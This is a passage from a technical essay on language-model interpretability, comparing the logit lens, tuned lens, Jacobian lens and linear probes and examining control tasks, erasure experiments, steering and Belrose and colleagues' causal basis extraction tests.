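where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant for numerical stability. This direction separates the contexts in which the model is about to say $w$ from the others. It involves no distillation and no translator. Yet it also sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers. What the two methods have in common is that both fit a linear predictor of the output, so the fault probably lies there and not in some detail of how Belrose and colleagues train.

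An early answer from a trained translator can reflect information the model has already computed. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) gave a 12-layer model of his own design the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant words only at layers 9 to 11. With a tuned lens, a unit at layer 3 already promotes "worst" and one at layer 5 decodes to "opposite". Oskin concludes that the middle layers compute an abstract structure (a superlative and its antonym) and that the last layers choose the word.

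The word "opposite" counts in Oskin's favour because it isn't the output, so a translator trained to predict outputs is unlikely to have added it. The "worst" at layer 3 is much less convincing because it ranks fifth, in a list headed by "confusion" and "highlight". Oskin also compares the lenses at different positions, reading the logit lens at the final position and the tuned lens at whichever position is most relevant to the task, so some of the six-layer difference may come from position.

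### Do early layers really guess common words?

The frequency route matters most for Gupta and colleagues' claim, based on tuned lens readouts, that models begin by guessing common words. The details of their two validity checks, which the previous section summarized, show how much each check can establish.

The first check compares each word's average probability at a given layer with its average at the final layer. In the four plotted layers of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave frequent words far too little probability at early layers.

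Training all but guarantees the tuned lens's match. Leaving out the normalisation step, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the bias vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_\ell} = W_U^\top(\bar q - \bar p),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average readout and $\bar p$ the average final output. Training settles only when this is zero, which means that the two averages match in every direction the bias vector can adjust. A well-trained translator therefore passes the check whether or not the state contains anything.

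Gupta and colleagues ran the retraining experiment because frequent events dominate KL divergence, so a translator might learn good maps only for frequent words. They chose "the", which makes up 4% to 5% of the corpus, and reduced its influence on the loss to that of a word ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top word at early layers, far ahead of words that are actually in that frequency range.

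The training may still have favoured "the" indirectly, because the translator doesn't learn a separate score for each word. It moves the state, which the unembedding then uses to score the whole vocabulary. If the translator still learns to move early states towards words like "a" and "its", it may also raise the score of "the". The experiment changed the weight of only one word, so it can't rule this out.

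They also argue that a flaw in the loss would show up at every layer, since they train each translator separately with the same objective, but frequent words dominate only at early layers. This is evidence against a flaw in the loss, but not against a decoder that falls back on word frequencies when it gets little information from the state, because that would also happen mainly at early layers.

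The logit lens results in the same appendix point towards the bias vector as the source of the tuned lens's common words. At early layers, the logit lens's top words come mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent. If Pythia's early translators resemble Claude's, with a matrix close to the identity, then the two lenses differ mostly by the bias, which would account for most of the common words. Gupta and colleagues treat the logit lens as unable to decode these layers, which may also be true. The state may hold nothing that either lens can turn into a sensible next word, and the tuned lens may output an average prediction instead.

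### Mars and red in a toy model

A small example shows how a translator and an average Jacobian can read different words from the same state. The state has three coordinates. One is the score for "Mars", one is the score for "red", and the third, $c$, is 1 if the prompt asks for a colour and 0 if not. Every prompt mentions Mars, so that coordinate is always 1, and 2% of prompts ask for a colour. "Red" starts at 0. A later layer then writes

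$$\text{red} = 10 \times \text{ReLU}(\text{Mars} + c - 1.5),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On a colour question the sum is 0.5 and the layer writes 5. On any other prompt the sum is −0.5 and it writes nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no normalisation.

Suppose a translator decodes the state just before that layer. Since $c$ is always 0 or 1, the affine rule $\text{red} = 5c$ reproduces the layer's output exactly on every prompt. Its KL divergence from the final output is zero, so distillation can't find a better rule. On a colour question, this translator gives "red" a score of 5 and "Mars" a score of 1, although the model hasn't yet written anything to "red".

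The Jacobian depends on the slope of the ReLU, which is 10 on colour questions and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over prompts, the derivative of "red" is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 with respect to each of "Mars" and $c$. "Mars" passes through unchanged. On a colour question, the lens therefore reads "Mars" at 1 and "red" at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

If a share $q$ of prompts ask for a colour, the score for "red" is $20q$. It overtakes "Mars" once $q$ exceeds 5%:

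| Readout on a colour question, before the layer runs | Mars | red |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Distilled translator | 1 | 5 |
| Average Jacobian, 2% colour questions | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average Jacobian, 5% colour questions | 1 | 1 |
| Average Jacobian, 10% colour questions | 1 | 2 |
| The model's final state | 1 | 5 |

So the J-lens can also show a result before the model has computed it. That doesn't happen in this example because the step is rare in the text used for averaging. Most individual questions are rare in ordinary text, but some associations are common, and for those we should expect the J-lens to show the result early.

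Because every prompt mentions Mars, this version can't separate correlation from computation. Suppose half the prompts are about Earth, with a matching rule that writes "blue". The best least-squares affine fit on a Mars colour question now gives "red" 2.55, "blue" 2.45 and "Mars" 1. The fit identifies the answer as a colour but barely favours "red" over "blue", much as Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens.

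Distillation minimises KL divergence rather than squared error, and an affine map can do better than the least-squares fit. Dropping the ReLU gives $\text{red} = 10(\text{Mars} + c - 1.5)$ and $\text{blue} = 10(\text{Earth} + c - 1.5)$. For a Mars colour question these are 5 and −5, and when the prompt doesn't ask for a colour both are negative. The right word ranks first in all four cases, so the map has done the whole step. Whether training would find this map depends on the rest of the vocabulary, because it gives some unlikely words much lower logits than the model does, and KL divergence penalises that.

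In this example, the tuned lens correctly shows that the answer can be predicted from the state, but the 5 it decodes doesn't mean the model has already written that answer there.

### Regression and derivatives

Nanda argues that regression also captures what later layers usually compute from a concept, but that a derivative should not. For example, a Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to say if it thought about basketball very slightly more. In his account, this change is too small to switch any nonlinearity on or off, so the further processing doesn't happen and the lens shows only what is in the state.

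The toy model supports most of this account. A tiny change can't switch the ReLU on, but on colour questions the ReLU is already on and passes the change through with a slope of 10, so the derivative on those prompts includes the later step. Averaging dilutes this contribution because the slope is zero on 98% of prompts. So the J-lens is protected by the averaging as well as by the smallness of the change.

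There is also a result linking the two methods, which Gurnee and colleagues use to motivate the template lens. By Stein's lemma, if $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a well-behaved function, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x - \mu)\big].$$

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope of the best least-squares line. For Gaussian states, a regression lens and a Jacobian lens would therefore be the same, as long as the output depended only on the state being decoded. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) extends this to a general account of the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear readout, with correction terms for non-Gaussian states and nonlinear layers.

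In the toy model the flag $c$ is 0 on 98% of prompts and 1 on the rest, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. The regression slope is 5 and the average derivative is 0.2. If $c$ were Gaussian with 2% of prompts above 0.5, both would be 0.2. Many interpretability researchers think that concepts in language models behave like the flag, absent on most text and strongly present on a little. If so, the tuned lens and J-lens should disagree most about the concepts people want to read.

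### Controls

The simplest way to measure how much of a tuned lens's performance comes from the translator is to build the lens up in stages and report the KL divergence at each. A constant lens gives the score that word frequencies alone can reach. Adding a learned bias to the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues describe as a step toward the full method, shows what the state contributes without any change of coordinates. The full translator then shows what the matrix adds. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same comparison in reverse when they removed the bias from Claude's early translators.

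In a second control, shuffling, a researcher feeds the translator the hidden state from a different prompt and checks whether the readout still matches the original output. Any remaining agreement comes from the corpus. Random shuffling mostly detects frequency effects. Shuffling among prompts that ask the same kind of question is more demanding. For example, if the lens receives a state from a question about Earth instead of one about Mars and the readout is still "red", the lens was relying on the type of question.

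The third control is to fit translators on the hidden states of a randomly initialised copy of the model. They are trained to predict the trained model's output, since the untrained copy's own output is close to meaningless. Random layers still pass on the identity of the current token, so the translators can learn which words tend to follow which. Their score measures how well a translator can do when the model has computed nothing useful.

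The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* show, for the J-lens, why such a control is worth running. Lens directions from a randomly initialised model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with those from the fully trained one. This is because the residual stream carries every state through to the top, trained or not, so each lens direction contains the word's own unembedding direction. After subtracting that shared part, the similarity fell to 0.008. The same caution applies to the similarity of 0.9 between early tuned lens and logit lens directions, which both include the unembedding direction. Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias and compared readouts, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a cosine.

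None of these controls detects a translator that does the later step correctly. Its readout depends on the right state, beats every baseline, and changes from "red" to "blue" when Earth replaces Mars. To detect it, researchers have to edit the model itself at a layer where the lens already shows the answer. If replacing "Mars" there still changes the model's answer, the model was still using it. Nanda cites Anthropic experiments in which swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the model's answer considerably more often than swapping the answer word did. In his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at.

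## How do lenses compare with probes?

Years before the tuned lens, researchers were already debating whether a trained decoder such as a probe reads an answer from the model or learns to produce it. To train a probe, a researcher runs a frozen model on labeled text, saves the state at one layer for each example, and fits a small classifier to predict the label, such as whether a word is a noun, from the saved state. If the classifier does well on new examples, something in the states predicts the label.

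### What each decoder can learn

Leaving out normalisation, a linear probe and the lenses share one form:

$$\text{readout}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(M h_\ell + c).$$

The logit lens sets $M = W_U$, the unembedding, and fits nothing. The tuned lens sets $M = W_U A_\ell$, so training can change how it re-expresses the state but not the vocabulary it reads into. A probe's $M$ has one row per label, and training sets every entry. For a model with 2,560 numbers in each state, this gives:

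| Decoder | Numbers fitted per layer | Fitted to | Can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | nothing | any single token |
| Tuned lens | about 6.6 million | the model's final output | any single token |
| Linear probe, yes or no | about 2,600 | the researcher's labels | one property |
| Linear probe, 45 word classes | about 115,000 | the researcher's labels | one of 45 classes |

The tuned lens has far more learned parameters than most linear probes, but researchers don't choose a property for it to detect. A probe can read any property that someone can label, including one that no single word names, but it may learn whatever happens to separate the labelled examples. The tuned lens may predict an output that the model doesn't compute until later layers. The logit lens can misread early states, but it can't learn a false pattern because it isn't trained.

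### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared probes' accuracy on a real task and a control task to measure how much a probe learns by itself. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using states from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

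| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, so accuracy alone would not reveal that the large one can memorise nearly anything. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer. Probe accuracy can therefore peak at the layer where memorising is easiest.

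Selectivity does not apply to the logit lens, which has no trained parameters of its own that could memorise a mapping. A tuned lens is trained without labels, but its translator can still memorise which words the model usually predicts after each word. One could test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed output distribution, taken from an unrelated word, and training a translator to predict that distribution in every context. If this translator matched its targets nearly as well as the tuned lens matches the model's real outputs, a low KL divergence on real outputs would be weak evidence about what the layers had computed.

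The control has to match the shortcut that a decoder could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when a researcher patches them into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and against this one all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. (The scores here are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

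Control tasks also assume that random labels can't be in the representation, so only the probe can have learned them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The assumption is doubtful because a state that identifies its word already determines the word's random label.

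### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's cross-entropy. Take a yes-or-no property with both answers equally common, so that $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits proves that the state contains at least 0.4 bits about the property, and a larger probe that reaches 0.1 proves at least 0.9. Both bounds are true of the same state, so the better probe is always more informative. On this view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a state encoding the answer.

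By the data-processing inequality, the states of a model such as BERT (an earlier transformer that predicts missing words) contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that probing may not be scientifically well grounded until someone defines how easy information must be to extract.

They replace the control task with a control function, which discards part of the state. The gain is the information in the full state minus the information that remains after the function is applied. When the function kept only the word's identity, the estimates for parts of speech were higher with BERT's full states than with word identity alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, the full states gave higher estimates in every language, but by at most 12%.

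The bound applies to any decoder, so a lens also gives a minimum for what a state contains. By this standard, skipping ahead is not an error, because the answer is predictable from the state. But people use lenses to find out what a model has computed by a given layer, and for that purpose it matters how easily the answer can be extracted. The logit lens is strict about this, since a word appears only if the model's own output layer can already decode it. Finding a word with the logit lens is therefore stronger evidence that the model has computed it than finding it with a trained probe, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that the model hasn't.

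Measuring the gain over a baseline is also useful for lenses. A simple baseline is a table of the model's average predictions after each word, regardless of what came before it. If a tuned lens can't beat this table at some layer, its readouts at that layer are not evidence that the model has used the context.

### Erasing a property

Control tasks and mutual information don't show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing a property from BERT's states and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier could beat guessing the most common label by more than one point. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

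BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal. (The words were visible to it, which makes the task easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
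| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. The clearest evidence that the model uses what probes find came from fine-grained parts of speech. Erasing them did far more damage than random removal, and supplying the correct labels again, with some retraining, brought accuracy back to 92.7%. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as erasing the relations.

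Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could decode a property and how important that property was to the model (p = 0.871), although six properties are too few to rule one out. How much the model used a property also depended on the task. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered the model's accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

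This objection applies fully to lenses, because a lens readout is no better evidence than a probe that the model uses the decoded information. Researchers can also use erasure with lenses, since each word has a lens direction they can remove, and Belrose and colleagues took amnesic probing as the starting point for their own causal test. However, a null result is weaker evidence with a lens, because removing the lens direction for "Mars" may leave the planet readable elsewhere in the state, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed directions until no linear classifier could find the property.

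### Properties without a word

A lens can only show tokens, and many properties of a model's state have no corresponding token. Jia and Mu (2026) studied one such property in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct step-by-step answers from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, planted an error in one step, cut the text off there and had the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it openly, and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer.

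Jia and Mu couldn't separate faithful from unfaithful examples with the logit lens. They decoded the answer token's score at every layer, but the curves looked the same for both groups, and the average gap at the second-to-last layer was 0.017. So they trained probes on states from three positions around the error. The best probes identified ignored errors with 79.4% accuracy (12.2 points above always guessing the most common class) and followed errors with 86.2%.

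The comparison is uneven because the probes had labels and three positions, while the lens supplied only a single token's score. Still, it shows that the answer token's score gives little information about how the model treats its own reasoning.

Probe results also depend heavily on the labels. When Jia and Mu labelled the continuations with keyword rules, a probe that sorted them into the three behaviours reached 99.9%. The same kind of probe on the same states reached only 75.0% with labels from a language model acting as judge. The score dropped because the keyword rules had picked up wording from the planted errors. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, the probe for ignored errors was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "ignored".

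That probe may partly recognise which dataset a question comes from. The model ignored the error in 94.5% of continuations on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and in about 40% on the two harder datasets. Ignored errors made up about 67% of the probe's examples, which suggests that roughly half came from GSM8K. A classifier that only recognised GSM8K would then be right 76% to 79% of the time. The dataset probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy, because the probes were still at least 13 points more accurate than always guessing the most common class on a sample with fewer ignored errors, where recognising GSM8K would help less. Shuffling labels within each dataset, like the shuffling within positions described above, would measure how much accuracy the dataset doesn't explain.

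Lens readouts do better when a classifier combines them across layers. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, predicted whether six open models had answered factual questions correctly. They gave one classifier a summary of the lens readouts at every layer, including how uncertain each readout was and where it ranked the chosen word, and gave another the raw hidden state from the single best layer. The classifier using logit lens features had a higher area under the ROC curve in 11 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 0.22. On accuracy, each classifier scored higher in six. The logit lens did slightly better than the tuned lens on all three models that had a tuned lens.

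The lens features can't contain more information than the states they came from, so their advantage must come from making that information easier to extract or from covering more states. Both are plausible. The lens classifier received every layer, including the last, and the last layer's uncertainty, which amounts to the model's own confidence, was among the most useful features. Liu and colleagues also used random forests, which split on one number at a time and may handle thousands of raw coordinates badly. Even so, the result suggests that readers may miss things in a lens grid because they look at the top words and ignore the rest of the distribution.

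### Changing the output with probe and lens directions

Jia and Mu also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. At layer 21, they added and subtracted the probe's direction for followed errors at several strengths. This had no meaningful effect over 11,556 generations. Continuations that had ignored the error never switched to a wrong answer (0 of 726), and about 94% of those that had followed it still ended wrong. Random directions gave the same results. A set of eight probe directions at the strongest setting did change 24.6% of the followed errors, but the sample was small (14 of 57). The null result is limited to additive edits, and it is compatible with the probe detecting a sign of what the model will do rather than a cause of it.

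*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest comparison of this kind. It tests the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People or models label the features afterwards. The paper also tests steering vectors, which are differences between average states on contrasting texts.

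To edit a state with a lens, the researchers converted it into word scores, raised the score of one word above all others, and mapped the scores back into a state with an approximate inverse of the unembedding. To edit with a probe, they added the probe's direction to the state. The targets were ten topics, including "coffee", "yoga" and "San Francisco". The models continued 210 open-ended prompts for 30 tokens, and an edit succeeded if the topic word appeared in the continuation. A separate language model rated coherence, and its ratings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 with human ratings.

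Among edits that kept coherence within one point of the unedited average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors all had a worse trade-off between success and coherence and needed much larger edits to succeed, even though every probe had classified its topic with 100% accuracy in both training and testing. Only a supervised dictionary, available for one layer of Gemma2-2b, performed comparably to the lenses. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than all of these methods wherever the researchers could try it.

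The lenses lost their lead on broader targets. Bhalla and colleagues steered towards religious references and gendered language by raising ten related words at once, but they couldn't use the logit lens to make a model write in French, because no set of words stands for writing in French. No method worked consistently on these targets. They conclude that lenses are most useful for explanation, and that prompting and steering vectors are more promising for control. They report that AxBench, an independent 2025 benchmark of steering methods, had similar results, though it didn't include lenses.

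The test favours lenses, which weakens it as evidence about faithfulness. An edit counts as a success if the model says the word, and a logit lens direction at the last layer raises that word's score in the model's output. In GPT-2 small, at a fixed strength, lens edits worked far better in late layers than in early ones, as one would expect if they acted mainly on the output. So the 50% and 60% success rates show that lens directions are good at making a model say a word, but not that a model was using "yoga" when the word appeared in a readout. Even the smallest lens edits noticeably reduced coherence.

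Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which each method moved a state for the same topic. The two lenses moved it in similar directions, and so did probes and steering vectors. The sparse autoencoders' directions were somewhat similar to the probes' and nearly at right angles to the lenses', even when all the edits succeeded. The researchers tentatively suggest that probes and sparse autoencoders mostly represent words the model has already read, while the logit and tuned lenses represent the word it is about to write. If so, a probe that detects "coffee" in a state and a lens that doesn't show it may both be accurate.

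## Does the model rely on the directions the tuned lens relies on?

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues ran the first systematic causal test of a lens. They were concerned that a translator, like any trained probe, might do well by relying on features that the model itself does not use, so they adapted amnesic probing, the erasure method that Elazar and colleagues had applied to BERT.

Belrose and colleagues set two conditions for the tuned lens. First, if editing the state along some direction changes the lens's output a lot, the same edit should change the model's output a lot. Second, the two outputs should change in the same way, which they call stimulus-response alignment. For example, an edit that doubles the lens's probability for "dog" should have a similar effect on the model's probability. Both tests assume that a feature is a single direction in the residual stream, which they acknowledge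 is a simplification.

### Finding the directions the lens relies on

To erase a direction, the researchers set the state's component along it to the average value over a dataset. For a unit vector $v$ and an average state $\bar h$, the edited state is

$$r(h, v) = h + v\,\langle v,\ \bar h - h\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets are a dot product. They chose the average over zero because a component can be large and nearly constant. Suppose it always lies between 9 and 11. The later layers may rely on it as a fixed offset, so setting it to zero would do a lot of damage although it carries almost no information about the input. Setting it to 10 removes the information and keeps the offset.

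The influence of a direction is how much the output changes, on average, when the researchers erase it:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

Here $f$ is any function that turns a state into a distribution over words, so the formula applies to both a lens and the model's remaining layers.

Causal basis extraction then searches for the directions with the most influence on the lens. It finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on:

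$$v_i = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \sigma(v; f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle v, v_j\rangle = 0 \ \text{ for all } j < i.$$

This method resembles principal component analysis, but with influence in place of variance. Belrose and colleagues measured influence on a batch of 131,072 tokens. They started the search from the singular vectors of the translator's matrix, which was faster than starting from random directions.

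Each new direction should have less influence than the one before, because each search covers a smaller space. But the optimiser sometimes misses the best direction, so the directions were sorted by influence afterwards. The method is slow because it runs one search for every dimension of the state at every layer.

The search does not involve the model. It produces a list of directions the lens relies on, and researchers can then check whether the model relies on them too.

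### Do the same directions matter to the model?

The main result comes from layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model. The researchers ran text through the model, erased one direction from the states at that layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the original and edited outputs. They repeated this for each direction, so they had a measure of its influence on the model as well as on the lens.

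A direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was influential in the lens but not in the model. The second finding is more important, because if the translator relied on an accidental correlation, erasing the direction it used would change the readout but not the model's output.

The model was also somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the directions that mattered least to the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. Some of this difference probably arises because the researchers erased each direction at every position at once, and attention carries the effects from earlier positions to later ones, whereas a lens decodes one position at a time. The model may also use these directions for things the lens doesn't decode. The test starts from what the lens relies on, so it can't show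 that the lens covers everything the model relies on.

It is hard to say how impressive 0.89 is, because Belrose and colleagues ran this test only on the tuned lens. A score for the logit lens, or for a deliberately bad lens, would have given a baseline. There are reasons to expect a fairly high score from almost any decoder. The average squared size of the edit is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(h,v) - h\|^2 = v^\top \Sigma\, v,$$

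where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states. This is the variance of the states along $v$. If states hardly vary along a direction, erasing it barely changes them, so it has almost no influence on the lens or the model. If they vary a lot, the edit is large for both. Part of the correlation must therefore reflect the size of the edit. Ranking the same directions by variance alone, and checking how well that predicts their influence on the model, would show how much.

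In a separate experiment on Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues deleted each layer in turn. Only deleting the first had much effect, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. This suggests that neighbouring layers represent things in similar ways, so much of what the residual stream contains at layer 18 probably reaches the output with modest changes. The model and the lens then apply the same unembedding to it.

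The absence of directions that matter only to the lens is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a state stores the same number $z$, which averages zero, in two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. The model reads only $a$ and the lens reads only $b$, so the lens relies entirely on something the model ignores. Erasing $b$ by itself would reveal this. But the search looks for the largest effect on the lens, and a direction tilted between the two coordinates, 67.5 degrees from $a$, has a larger effect than $b$:

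| Direction erased | Change in $b$, which the lens reads | Change in $a$, which the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ alone | 1.00 $z$ | 0 |
| The search's first direction | 1.21 $z$ | 0.50 $z$ |
| The search's second direction | 0.21 $z$ | 0.50 $z$ |

Because the two coordinates always agree, erasing the tilted direction overshoots on $b$ and also removes half of $a$. So neither direction the search returns affects the lens without affecting the model. The rank correlation offers some protection, since here the two directions matter equally to the model and very unequally to the lens. Real states won't have perfect copies like this, but many of their coordinates are correlated, so the same thing would happen to a lesser degree.

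### Do the outputs change in the same way?

Influence measures only the size of a change. Suppose the lens and the model both give "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" and "fish" 0.25 each. An edit then moves the lens towards "cat". Here are two ways the model could respond:

| | dog | cat | fish | Change in bits | Alignment with the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
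| Lens after the edit | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Model after the edit, first case | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Model after the edit, second case | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The KL divergence is the same in both cases, but only in the first does the model also move towards "cat".

Belrose and colleagues compute the alignment with Aitchison geometry, a set of rules for adding, subtracting and comparing probability distributions. Their formula amounts to a weighted correlation. For each word $v$, let $s_v$ be the change in the log of the lens's probability and $r_v$ the change in the log of the model's. Then

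$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_v w_v (s_v - \bar s)(r_v - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v (s_v - \bar s)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_v w_v (r_v - \bar r)^2}},$$

where $w_v$ is the probability the model gave the word before the edit, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are averages with the same weights. The score runs from −1 to 1. Without the weights, the tens of thousands of words that the model would never say in that context would dominate the result. Like any correlation, the score ignores scale, so a lens that responds ten times as strongly as the model can still score 1.

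In this test, the researchers instead used resampling ablation. They took the state's component in the space spanned by the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced it with the same component from a state in a different, randomly chosen text. The model produced the new values itself, so the edited state should be fairly normal input for the later layers. The researchers edited one token at a time, which makes this a fairer comparison with a lens than erasing a direction everywhere.

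They ran the test at every layer of Pythia 160M. Alignment was higher at later layers, as expected, since fewer layers remain between the edit and the output. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This comparison gives the test a baseline, which the first test lacks, but each lens was scored on edits to its own ten directions rather than on a shared set.

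### A lens can pass both tests and still skip ahead

Training pushes the tuned lens to match the model's output on ordinary states. The causal tests check whether the lens still matches the model when those states are edited. This is harder, and a lens that ignores the state would fail because erasing a direction would never change its output. The tests also don't count agreement that comes from the translator's bias vector, which stays the same when the state changes. But the researchers chose edits that keep states close to normal, and the closer an edited state is to a normal one, the more the test resembles a check of the agreement that training already produced.

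A lens can score perfectly on these tests without showing any intermediate concepts. In the extreme case where the lens is the rest of the model, its influences are identical to the model's under the same edit, and its alignment is exactly 1. But its readout at every layer is the model's final answer.

The toy model from the discussion of translators shows the same thing with an affine lens. There, the flag $c$ marks the 2% of prompts that ask for a colour, and the distilled translator scores "red" as $5c$ before the later layer has written it. On a colour question, the edits give:

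| Edit before the later layer runs | Lens's score for "red" | Model's final score for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Erase $c$ (set it to its average, 0.02) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Erase the "red" coordinate (0 on every prompt) | 5 | 5 |

The translator and the model both depend on $c$, and erasing it lowers "red" in both, so the lens passes the test. But the last row confirms that the model has not written "red" when the lens shows it. Causal basis extraction would list the "red" coordinate among the directions that influence neither the lens nor the model, which counts in the lens's favour.

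Passing these tests is evidence that the lens draws on features the model also uses to produce its output, but not that the model uses the word shown in the grid. This is because the directions that causal basis extraction finds have no words attached, and the experiments never compare them with the words the lens displays. Testing whether the model uses a displayed "Texas" requires editing the state along the lens direction for "Texas", as Gurnee and colleagues later did with words from the J-lens.

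Belrose and colleagues ran one experiment in which they used a lens's decoded words to choose what to edit, though they edited the model's weights and not its hidden states. Each unit in a multi-layer perceptron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They decoded these vectors into lists of words, used an automatic toxicity scorer to find the most offensive lists, and switched off the corresponding units. Switching off 20 units in OPT-125M reduced the share of its continuations that the scorer labelled toxic from 0.50 to 0.43 when they chose the units with the logit lens, and to 0.39 with the tuned lens. Perplexity barely changed. Neither lens produced a significant reduction on four other small models, so the experiment is weak evidence that the decoded words reflect what the model computes.

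Both tests also average over tokens, so they can miss directions that rarely matter. They used general text, on models of 410 million parameters or fewer, without prompts that require a known intermediate concept. A direction that carries such a concept might matter on only one token in 10,000. If erasing it changed the output by 5 bits there, a very large effect, its average influence would still be only 0.0005 bits, a quarter of the smallest influence on the model that the researchers observed. The batch of 131,072 tokens would contain about 13 such tokens. A lens could handle these directions badly and still get a correlation of 0.89.

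### What later work adds

Few people seem to have run these tests since, though some planned to. *Attention Lens* (2023), which trains decoders for the outputs of individual attention heads, calls causal basis extraction essential for checking them but leaves it to future work. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) also lists it as future work. The amount of computation the tests need may be one reason.

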